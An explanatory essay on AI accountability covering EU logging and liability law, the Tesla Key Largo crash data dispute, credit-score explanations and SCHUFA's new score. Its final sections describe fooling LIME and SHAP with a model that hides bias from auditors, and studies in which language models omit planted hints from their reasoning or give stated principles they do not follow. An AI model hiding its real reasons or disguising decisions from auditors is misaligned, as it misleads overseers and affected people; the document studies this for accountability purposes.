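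Article 21 of the EU AI Act lets public authorities see a provider's logs if they give reasons. It does not give the same access to a person harmed by the provider's system, though the Act elsewhere gives some people a right to an explanation.

Article 73 requires a provider to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory lending could count. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The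 first report may be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. That rule is valuable because companies naturally respond to a dangerous fault by installing an update, which may destroy the version that failed. The EU's approach otherwise differs from aviation's, since the company investigates itself and reports to a body that can act against it.

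Most of these duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates for Chapter III, which contains the duties to keep logs:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts

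The regulation did not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report incidents has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter, so it is hard to see how an authority could enforce it before December 2027.

The logging duties will apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to keep logs under the Act.

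The list of high-risk systems also fits the criterion of severity, reversibility and surviving evidence poorly. The agent that deleted a year of invoices is not high-risk, and an agent that can empty a bank account is high-risk only if somebody uses it for a listed purpose. Cars have their own rules. According to White & Case, the 2026 regulation also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime and left its AI rules to further legislation. The delivery robot probably counts as machinery. Lifts remain under the full regime, but software that only chooses where a lift stops is probably not a safety component.

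### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

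The car had recorded the data needed for the case. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that it uploaded a "collision snapshot", including what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers moments after the impact. The servers confirmed receipt, and the car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a highway patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

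The family and Angulo sued, and their lawyers began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent the snapshot. In October 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found the data, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to penalize Tesla by entering judgment against it, or at least by treating the car as defective. She refused, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Such severe penalties usually require bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and a finding that no lesser penalty would be enough. Judge Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld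 or tried to destroy data. The plaintiffs also had everything they needed three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay what the search had cost them.

This reasoning follows the usual rules, but it meant that the plaintiffs received a smaller remedy partly because their hacker had succeeded. If he had failed, their case would have suffered more, but they couldn't have proved that Tesla had the data. The computers had survived only because the highway patrol kept them. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), a lawyer advises Tesla owners to ask their insurers to keep a wrecked car until someone has found out what happened.

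The two sides still disagreed about blame after the data was recovered. A video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Tesla also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and that the detections came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer. An investigator who reads "pedestrian detected" in a log therefore has to check whether the software controlling the car could use that information.

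In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, and the company had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Tesla, the judge ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts later told the press she thought jurors had understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. If she was right, Tesla was punished for something the judge had not found proved, but juries don't give reasons, so she may have been wrong.

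Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that on 9 November the company was still asking a federal appeals court to throw the verdict out.

The case supports only half of the fourth premise. Tesla's car recorded plenty even though no law required it to record what its cameras detected, but the family had trouble getting the record from the company.

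### Europe's answer to a missing record

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, offers claimants a more predictable remedy. It holds makers of defective products strictly liable and, as Inside Privacy notes, covers AI and other software. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, claimants also gain access to evidence, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link unless the company proves otherwise.

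A claimant who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and she doesn't have to prove bad faith. Under this rule, Tesla's failure to produce the snapshot might have been enough for a presumption of defect, even if it was an honest mistake. Tesla could still have tried to rebut the presumption, or argued that McGee alone caused the crash.

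The directive deals less directly with companies that never made a record to disclose. It also presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and its preamble applies this to products without legally required logging. Many AI systems have no such requirement to break until the AI Act's postponed duties begin. People harmed by these systems can use a third route, which allows the court to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. But showing this may be harder when the product records less.

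Logs may also be deleted before the time to sue runs out. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months. The pedestrian should complain in writing at once, because a company will find it much harder to justify deleting a log after a complaint than deleting it on schedule.

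The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them within the new ones. Member states must change their national law by the same date, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more states had draft legislation. If a state is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

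Courts may also apply the presumptions differently. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* calls the disclosure duties and the presumptions particularly challenging for German law, which does not generally require parties to give evidence to their opponents. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions because it fears inconsistent national rules and more lawsuits.

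The directive compensates individuals for injury, including psychological harm, and for damage to property and private data. Even with a presumption in their favour, the bookkeeper's firm can't use it to recover the cost of its deleted invoices, and a refused borrower can't claim for the loan he didn't get.

### How much a missing record should count

A presumption is useful partly because it changes what companies do before an accident. Suppose people hurt by a company's robots would win 60 percent of their claims with the logs and 20 percent without them. A company that loses its logs then avoids two-thirds of its payouts. Making it repay the cost of the search, as Judge Bloom did, may not outweigh that. To remove the incentive to lose logs, the court has to restore the claimants' chances to at least 60 percent when a log is missing.

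The presumption should cover only what the missing record would have shown. If the delivery robot's brake timings are missing, the court can presume that the brake command went out late, but it has no reason to presume that the lens was also dirty. The directive's broader presumption, that the whole product was defective, is simpler to apply and deters more strongly, but it could make a company liable for an accident that the lost data would have shown to be unavoidable.

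Whether the presumption applies should also depend on why the record is missing. A company that deletes a log after a complaint, or never makes one that the law requires, should face the presumption whether or not it meant to hide anything, but a company whose well-designed recorder burned in the accident should not. Other cases are harder, such as a small firm that kept nothing because no rule or custom required it to. The same three considerations could help a court decide these cases. For example, if the firm put a care robot in the home of somebody who lived alone, it should have known that there might be nobody else who could say what happened.

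## Kinds of explanation and how they are produced

The lender's log is of little use to the refused applicant until somebody turns it into an explanation he can understand. Several methods can do this, and they can give him different but true reasons for the same refusal.

An explanation can cover how a system works in general or why it produced one output. Mittelstadt calls these global and local explanations. In credit scoring, "we subtract points for missed payments" is global, and "your two missed payments lowered your score by 80 points" is local. Regulators mostly need global explanations, while applicants mostly need local ones. A local explanation can be easier to provide because naming one decisive input may be enough, even if nobody understands the whole model.

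Suppose the lender uses this formula, with income in thousands of pounds:

score = 300 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 300. The applicant earns £30,000, has missed two payments and moved to his current address a year ago. He scores 300 + 60 − 80 + 5 = 285, which is 15 points short. The lender could explain the refusal in four ways.

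| Kind of explanation | What it gives | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed rule | The rule that the system applies to everybody | The formula and the pass mark |
| Feature attribution | A share of the output for each input | Missed payments −60, income −20, address −15, compared with an average applicant |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change in the inputs that would have changed the result | "With £7,500 more income, you would have passed" |
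| Reasons in ordinary language | A short account in prose | "You have missed payments, and you moved recently" |

The disclosed rule is the most informative, because the applicant can work out the rest from it. He can also use it to check the lender's arithmetic, but the rule doesn't justify giving five points for each year at the same address.

If the rule contains too many numbers for anyone to follow, an engineer can build an approximation, such as a small decision tree trained to copy the model's answers. A tree that copied the formula above might include the rule "refuse anyone with two missed payments and an income below £37,500". That rule gives the right answer for the applicant, but it would wrongly refuse somebody who earns £35,000, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for four years, because the formula gives her a score of 310 and accepts her. Mittelstadt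 regards such approximations as tools for deriving explanations, and notes that an approximation fitted to a small group of similar cases is accurate only for that group.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

Anyone who divides a score among its inputs has to choose a baseline for comparison. The applicant got 60 points for his income, but that doesn't make it a strength, because nearly every applicant gets some points for income. The table compares him with an average applicant and with one the lender approved.

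| Input | Average applicant | Effect on his score | Approved applicant | Effect on his score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | −20 | £50,000 | −40 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | −60 | 2 | 0 |
| Years at address | 4 | −15 | 0 | +5 |
| Total | 380 points | −95 | 320 points | −35 |

Compared with the average applicant, the rejected loan applicant's main problem is his two missed payments. The approved applicant also missed two, so compared with her, his main problem is his income, while his year at the same address counts in his favour. Both answers are correct, but the first explains why he did worse than most people and the second explains why she got a loan and he didn't.

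A lender has some room to choose which reason it gives a rejected applicant, because the reason depends on whom it compares him with. If it knows that its records of missed payments are unreliable, it can compare him with an approved applicant whose record is similar. The explanation then won't mention missed payments, and he may never think to check the records. The lender should therefore name the comparison and use the same one for everybody. Applicants who only just passed seem a sensible choice, since a rejected applicant wants to know why he fell below the pass mark.

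Attribution also works for images. Rigillo's *AI Must Explain Itself* describes RISE, a method that produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that contributed to a label. RISE covers random parts of the picture and measures how the model's output changes. In a photograph of a white sheep and a black one, the map showed that the model had relied on the white sheep for the label "sheep" and had probably mistaken the black one for a cow. A similar map could help an accident investigator find out whether the delivery robot's detector was responding to the pedestrian or to the shop window behind her.

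### Shapley values

The lender's formula is linear, so an extra £1,000 of income adds two points for any applicant. This makes the score easy to divide among the inputs. Now suppose the lender also subtracts 30 points from anyone who earns less than £35,000 and has missed at least two payments. The applicant's score falls to 255, which is 125 below the average applicant's.

The extra 30 points come from income and missed payments together, so it isn't obvious how to divide them. One approach is to start with the average applicant and replace her details with his, one at a time. If income changes first, that takes off 20 points, and changing the missed payments then takes off 90. If the missed payments change first, that takes off 60, and changing income then takes off 50.

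The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among the players. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the score of a hypothetical person who has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the comparison person's values for the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, change before *i*. The second bracket is the effect of changing *i* at that point.

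With three inputs, that fraction is 1/3 if nothing else has changed, 1/6 for each case in which one other input has changed, and 1/3 if both have. Income's share is

(1/3)(−20) + (1/6)(−50) + (1/6)(−20) + (1/3)(−50) = −35.

The same calculation gives −75 for missed payments and −15 for the address, and the three add up to −125. The method splits the extra 30 points equally between income and missed payments. With the original formula, every order gives the same answer, so the Shapley values are the −20, −60 and −15 in the table.

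Shapley proved that only this method satisfies several reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that an input that never makes a difference gets a share of zero. The lender still has to choose the comparison, because the proof doesn't determine it.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twelve inputs have 4,096 possible sets and 250 have more than 10⁷⁵, so for large models software usually has to estimate the values from a sample. Many of the hypothetical people in the calculation could not exist, such as a 22-year-old whose credit card is 15 years old. The training data contains nobody like that, so the model's score for them may mean very little. The average applicant is also impossible, because nobody has half a missed payment. This does no harm in a linear formula, but with a more complicated model the lender should compare the applicant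 with many real people and average the results.

### Which change to report

A counterfactual explanation doesn't need a comparison person, but somebody still has to choose which change to report. The applicant was 15 points short under the original formula, and any of these would have been enough:

- £7,500 more income, for a score of 300
- one missed payment fewer, for a score of 325
- three more years at his address, for a score of 300

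He probably can't get a 25 percent pay rise, though he might reach the required income by applying jointly with a partner. Staying where he is requires no money, but it means waiting three years and perhaps turning down a job in another city. An extra £5,000 of income and one more year where he is would also be enough.

The remaining change is the most useful of the three if one of the missed payments on his record belongs to another man with the same name, because it shows him that correcting the record would get him the loan. Otherwise he can't act on it, since he can't go back and make a payment he missed. A lender that reported only changes a borrower can make in future would leave this one out.

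Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted counterfactuals to do both jobs, and also to help people understand decisions. They proposed finding them with a search that can be written as

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data and x′ is the data of a hypothetical person. The model gives that person the score f(x′), and y′ is the score they need. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the two people differ. For a given λ, the software looks for the x′ that minimizes the total. It then raises λ, which gives more weight to the gap between f(x′) and y′, and searches again until the gap is small enough. The result is a hypothetical person who is similar to the applicant but gets the desired score. The search requires the model's scores but not a readable account of how the model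 produces them.

The explanation an applicant receives depends on how distance is measured. The three authors recommend dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results. Suppose the typical variation is £10,000 for income, one for missed payments and two years for time at an address. The changes listed above then have distances of 0.75, 1 and 1.5, so the applicant hears about his income, because that distance is the smallest. If incomes typically varied by only £5,000, the distance for income would be 1.5, and he would hear about a missed payment instead.

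Unless the engineer restricts counts to whole numbers, the search will suggest impossible changes, such as 0.375 fewer missed payments. It also treats a score of 325 as an error when the target is 300, so a lender with a pass mark should penalise only scores below that mark.

Advice can be harder to predict when the model isn't linear. With the extra 30-point penalty, the applicant needs 45 more points, which would take nine more years at his address instead of three. He still needs a pay rise of only £7,500, because the penalty no longer applies once he earns £35,000. A rise to £34,000 would add only eight points, but the next £1,000 would add 32. Anyone who extrapolated from the first £1,000 would wrongly conclude that he needed a £22,500 rise.

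A person can also rule out changes that don't suit them. In Rigillo's invented dialogue, a refused applicant first hears that he should earn more. He asks what he can do apart from changing his income or job, and learns that repaying two loans would be enough. A lender could offer such a dialogue online, but it should say how long the answer will remain valid, since it may change its model before he has repaid the loans.

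### Putting the reasons into words

Most people would rather read a sentence than a list of numbers. A simple way to produce one is to store a phrase for each input, such as "missed payments", and print the phrases for the inputs that lowered the score most. The sentence depends on the same choice of comparison as the numbers, but the reader can no longer see that anyone made a choice. The sentence also leaves out how close the decision was. "Your income was too low" would be equally true of somebody who fell short by one point or by 100.

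An employee or a language model can write a better explanation if they have the score and the figures behind it. They could write, "You were 15 points short. We subtracted 40 points for each of two missed payments, in March and July last year. If either of these is wrong, please tell us." This uses part of the rule, says what counted against the applicant and suggests how to contest it. If the language model has only the application and the word "refused", it can still write a convincing letter, but the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with the score.

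### Models simple enough to disclose

Shapley values and counterfactual searches are useful mostly because people can't understand the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and courts should instead use models that people can understand from the start.

Her main argument is that when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table, such as debts and missed payments, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. If many models fit the data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She cites a short list of rules, using age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as Northpointe's commercial tool. A readable model also makes it easier to notice a typing error in somebody's file.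 When a second, simpler model is used to explain the first, the two must sometimes disagree, because otherwise the lender could use the simpler model instead.

A 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities tested this idea on home loans. Teams had to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could read, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. That is good evidence for one set of credit data, but it doesn't show that the same would hold for a lender with other data. Images are also much harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so the argument is more useful to the loan applicant than to the pedestrian. A lender can test it fairly easily by training both kinds of model on its own past loans, and Rudin would require the company to show that the complicated one is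 better.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026, Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, introduced a score that people can add up themselves. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and businesses use its scores to decide whether to offer someone a loan or a phone contract. The new score uses twelve features. A consumer lawyer quoted in Leitz's *Mehr Transparenz für Verbraucher* says the older scores used more than 250, while *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) puts the number at about 100. The table combines the points in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* with the conditions in mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*.

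| Criterion | Maximum points | How to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None in the past three years |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | No enquiries (three or more new contracts earn zero) |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one (more than three earn zero) |
| Time at current address | 94 | At least 20 years |
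| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | At least 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | At least 20 years |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | None (three or more earn zero) |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or a short time left (six years or more earns zero) |
| Mortgage | 55 | Have one (no mortgage earns zero) |
| Identity check | 38 | Pass one |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | At least two years, or no credit line |
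| Status of instalment loans | 19 | Have repaid one (an open loan earns zero) |

The maximums add up to 999. About 62 percent of people score 776 or more, which counts as excellent. The roughly 8 percent of people with an unpaid default get no score, so their explanation is a single rule.

heise online's *NextGen Scoring* describes how SCHUFA planned the change in 2024. It kept logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weighted contribution from each input to estimate the logarithm of the odds that someone will repay. An engineer can turn those contributions into points by rescaling them. The sum is simple only if one input's effect doesn't depend on another, so SCHUFA removed such interactions as far as possible. It also preferred risks that move in one direction. In its older data, the number of bank contracts made little difference up to five, but the sixth worsened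 the score, which is difficult to turn into advice.

One decision can still affect several criteria. Suppose a man with 800 points, including the maximum for all three loan criteria, takes out three instalment loans in a year, one of them with more than six years to run. He loses 66 points for the new loans, 61 for the time left to run and 19 because he now has an open loan. His score falls to 654, which takes him from "excellent" past "good" to "acceptable", before counting any enquiries the lenders made.

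SCHUFA says people can do this arithmetic without statistical expertise, but some still found their scores confusing. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that German consumer advice centres received between March and May. One man couldn't tell which factors had lowered his rating or how to improve it. Another had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

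Several of the complaints concern things the points can't explain. People who asked why their rating had dropped were comparing the new formula with an old one that SCHUFA had never fully disclosed, so the new points gave them only half of the answer. A man who asked "What has my flat to do with my finances?" wanted a justification. SCHUFA answers that people who stay at one address are statistically more likely to pay. The lawyer Blasek (2025) welcomed the new clarity but asked whether "our statistics say so" might replace one black box with another.

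Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most strongly (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). The answer depends on the comparison, so SCHUFA, too, has to choose one. For example, a 22-year-old who has just moved might lose close to 94 points for his address compared with a perfect score, but hardly any compared with other people his age.

Disclosure may also change how people behave. Some consumers told the advice centres they felt they had to stay with their providers to protect their scores. If people keep an expensive bank account only for the points, they will waste money on fees, and the age of an account will probably become a worse guide to who pays their bills.

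### What simplicity cost

The obvious test of Rudin's argument is whether the new score predicts defaults as well as the old ones did. Statisticians often measure this by pairing people who repaid with people who defaulted and counting how often the score ranks the person who repaid higher. Guessing would be right half the time. SCHUFA's public explanations of the new score don't include this figure. SCHUFA says independent experts have confirmed that its scoring procedures separate good risks from bad ones, but it doesn't say how well.

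The closest thing to an answer comes from Andre Muhle, a SCHUFA manager quoted by heise online. He said newer data alone would have made the score significantly better, but dropping factors that were hard to explain made it worse again, so SCHUFA expected to end up at about the old level. To use invented figures, the old score might rank 80 percent of pairs correctly, a complicated new one 83 percent and the simple new one 80 percent. SCHUFA could then truthfully report that accuracy hadn't fallen, even though the simple score was three percentage points less accurate than the complicated one would have been.

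If Muhle was right, SCHUFA's experience counts against the stronger claim that simple models lose no accuracy, although he gave no figures and a different simple model might have done better. A small loss of accuracy could still be worth accepting. Leitz reports that SCHUFA's data often contains errors, and a person who can see that an address or a loan is wrong can ask for a correction, which makes their score more accurate. Getting a correction isn't always easy. One man told his advice centre that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he paid for an official certificate.

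Business customers are better able than consumers to check SCHUFA's predictions. banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database* describes old records that SCHUFA keeps so that companies can test the current score. A consumer can check whether SCHUFA added up the points correctly, but not whether they are the right points.

### The score the lender used

A consumer may also be adding up a different score from the one the lender used. SCHUFA says individuals and companies now see the same score, but it reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25 percent of the companies that used its industry scores have switched to the new score. It expects about half to have switched by the end of 2026, and the rest have until the end of 2028.

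In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA had also been offering banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, without showing it to consumers. According to *Bericht*, a summary of their findings, SCHUFA sends out the mortgage score about 300 times a week, compared with about 300,000 times for the new standard score, but a mortgage is usually the largest loan a person takes. A few large customers can also buy summaries of people's borrowing to use in their own models. In dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, SCHUFA replies that it will show people the mortgage score once it becomes relevant to them, and that they can already see the data behind the summaries.

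Even a bank that uses the new score normally considers other things, such as income, which isn't among the twelve criteria. An applicant with 790 points could add them up correctly, see that her score counts as excellent, and still not know why the bank turned her down.

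## Whether an explanation gives the real reasons

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual reasons for the output. A letter of refusal can be plausible without being faithful, and a reader who can't examine the system may have no way to tell. True reasons can also sound odd. "The agent deleted your invoices because somebody told it not to trouble the user" is harder to believe than "the files had confusing labels", but a replay might show that the first explanation is correct.

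The basic test of an explanation has two parts. The tester changes a stated reason and sees whether the output changes. To look for omitted reasons, the tester adds a new influence and, if the output changes, checks whether the explanation includes it.

Suppose the lender uses the formula from the last section but secretly subtracts another 20 points for the applicant's postcode. The applicant scores 265 and needs 300, and the lender's letter gives his missed payments as the reason for refusal. That reason is real, because he would score 305 with one fewer missed payment. But an examiner would find the postcode penalty only by testing the formula with a different postcode. The examiner should also check the score, because a factor can change it without changing the decision. For example, the lender would still refuse a man with six missed payments if one were removed, even though his score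 would rise by 40 points.

### A biased model with innocent attributions

LIME and SHAP are widely used programs that produce feature attributions by feeding a model altered copies of a person's data. Many of these copies look unlike any real person, which gives a dishonest company an opening. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise the altered copies and used it to combine two models:

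e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person's data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from f, while the attribution software mostly analyzes the output of ψ.

In a test on data about 1,000 German borrowers, the real rule, f, decided by sex alone, and the disguise, ψ, used the size of the loan repayments relative to income. LIME ranked the repayments as the most important input for 91 percent of the borrowers in the test set, and the disguise worked on SHAP for 85 percent. In a test on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, f decided by race alone. LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up input first in every case, and SHAP failed to rank race first in 84 percent. SHAP's failure rate fell to 67 percent when ψ used two irrelevant inputs.

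The disguise has weaknesses. The version built to fool SHAP gave the biased answer for only 80 percent of the German borrowers, presumably because the detector misclassified some real people as altered copies. A version built for LIME did not fool SHAP, so it helps an examiner not to announce which program she will use. She could also ignore both programs and count how many men and women the lender accepted, which would expose a model that decides by sex alone. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), which combines ideas from the two programs.

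### Picking a convenient explanation

A lender that can choose among several defensible explanations doesn't need a disguise. The last section showed that the main reason can depend on the comparison. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add that it can also depend on the method, the method's settings and small differences between models. They used four attribution methods to explain one model's prediction about one person's income. One method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the 12 inputs, while another attributed the largest share to the ninth. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

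In their most worrying example, they trained one model properly on medical records, and it was 96 percent accurate. They trained another on the same records with randomly assigned diagnoses, so it had no real link between records and diagnoses to learn. The attributions for the two models were hard to tell apart.

They argue that a lender and an applicant it has refused have opposing interests, so the lender will prefer whichever explanation is hardest to contest. Nobody can prove that the lender chose wrongly, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation. An examiner could check that the explanation fits the model only if she can query the model, and they say that with this access she should ignore the explanation and test the model for discrimination herself.

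This is good advice for a regulator. It is less useful to the applicant, who wants to know what counted against him even if the model is fair on average. Explanations can also be false even when there is no single correct one. If the lender writes that £7,500 more income would have been enough, anyone who can query the model can check this. But the argument does show that a lender shouldn't be free to choose the method after seeing the case. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to models simple enough to read, though they knew of no research that had tested such models between parties with opposing interests.

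### Planting a hint

A language model can explain its own reasons, either in its chain of thought or in its answer. To test such an explanation, researchers add something to the prompt to influence the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and co-authors established this method in 2023 and found, for example, that models followed a pattern in the order of the answers, or a suggestion in the question, without mentioning it in their reasoning.

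Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a recent version of the experiment, which works as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random.
3. Ask again with a hint towards that option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
4. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
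5. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint. Young reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 percent of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate that an explanation gives the real reasons.

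Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 70 percent. The rates ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were only weakly related to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in this test, almost twice its earlier rate. This does not show that models became much more candid in a year, because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and the judge, another language model, applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an average of 83 percent. Models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 54 percent of cases by the first judge's count, a lower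 rate than for most other hints, but in 97 percent by the second count, the highest rate for any hint. The keyword search accepted any mention of a professor, whereas the first judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

A model may also switch to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model first answered correctly and by asking for open-ended answers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options.

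Most people see only a model's answer, not its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two across 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the result. In 55 percent of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer left it out, and in another 12 percent neither mentioned it. If a lender used such a model to write letters to applicants, an auditor with the chain of thought could often find an influence that the letter omitted.

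### Asking the model directly

In December 2025, Mehta tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). The models mentioned hints in only 21 percent of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99 percent of the time.

The 21 percent isn't comparable with Young's figures, because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it. A model that works out the right answer itself has less reason to mention a bad hint. The 99 percent is doubtful too, because the question encourages models to answer yes. In another condition, Mehta told models in advance to look for hints and report them. The models reported every hint, but they also reported one 68 percent of the time when there was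 none. An investigator who asks an agent whether a particular email influenced it may therefore learn very little from a yes.

### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave something out without being false, since any short account of a huge calculation has to omit most of it. They asked small models the same hinted questions many times. One model, Gemma 3 4B, had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. They infer that many of the attempts that didn't mention the hint were incomplete, not unfaithful. But the other two models stayed below 50 percent, and when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

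Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still have value. That is less reassuring for an applicant, who receives only one letter. If the letter leaves out the factor that decided his case, he can't contest that factor, even if another letter would have mentioned it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid planted hints altogether. If an explanation gives a model's real reasons, they argue, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave other language models one decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to predict the decision about a similar patient, with and without the first model's explanation. Their measure is

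gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Models' explanations of their own decisions helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This is the best evidence that such explanations contain information about how a model decides.

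Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a driverless car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 was following the principle.

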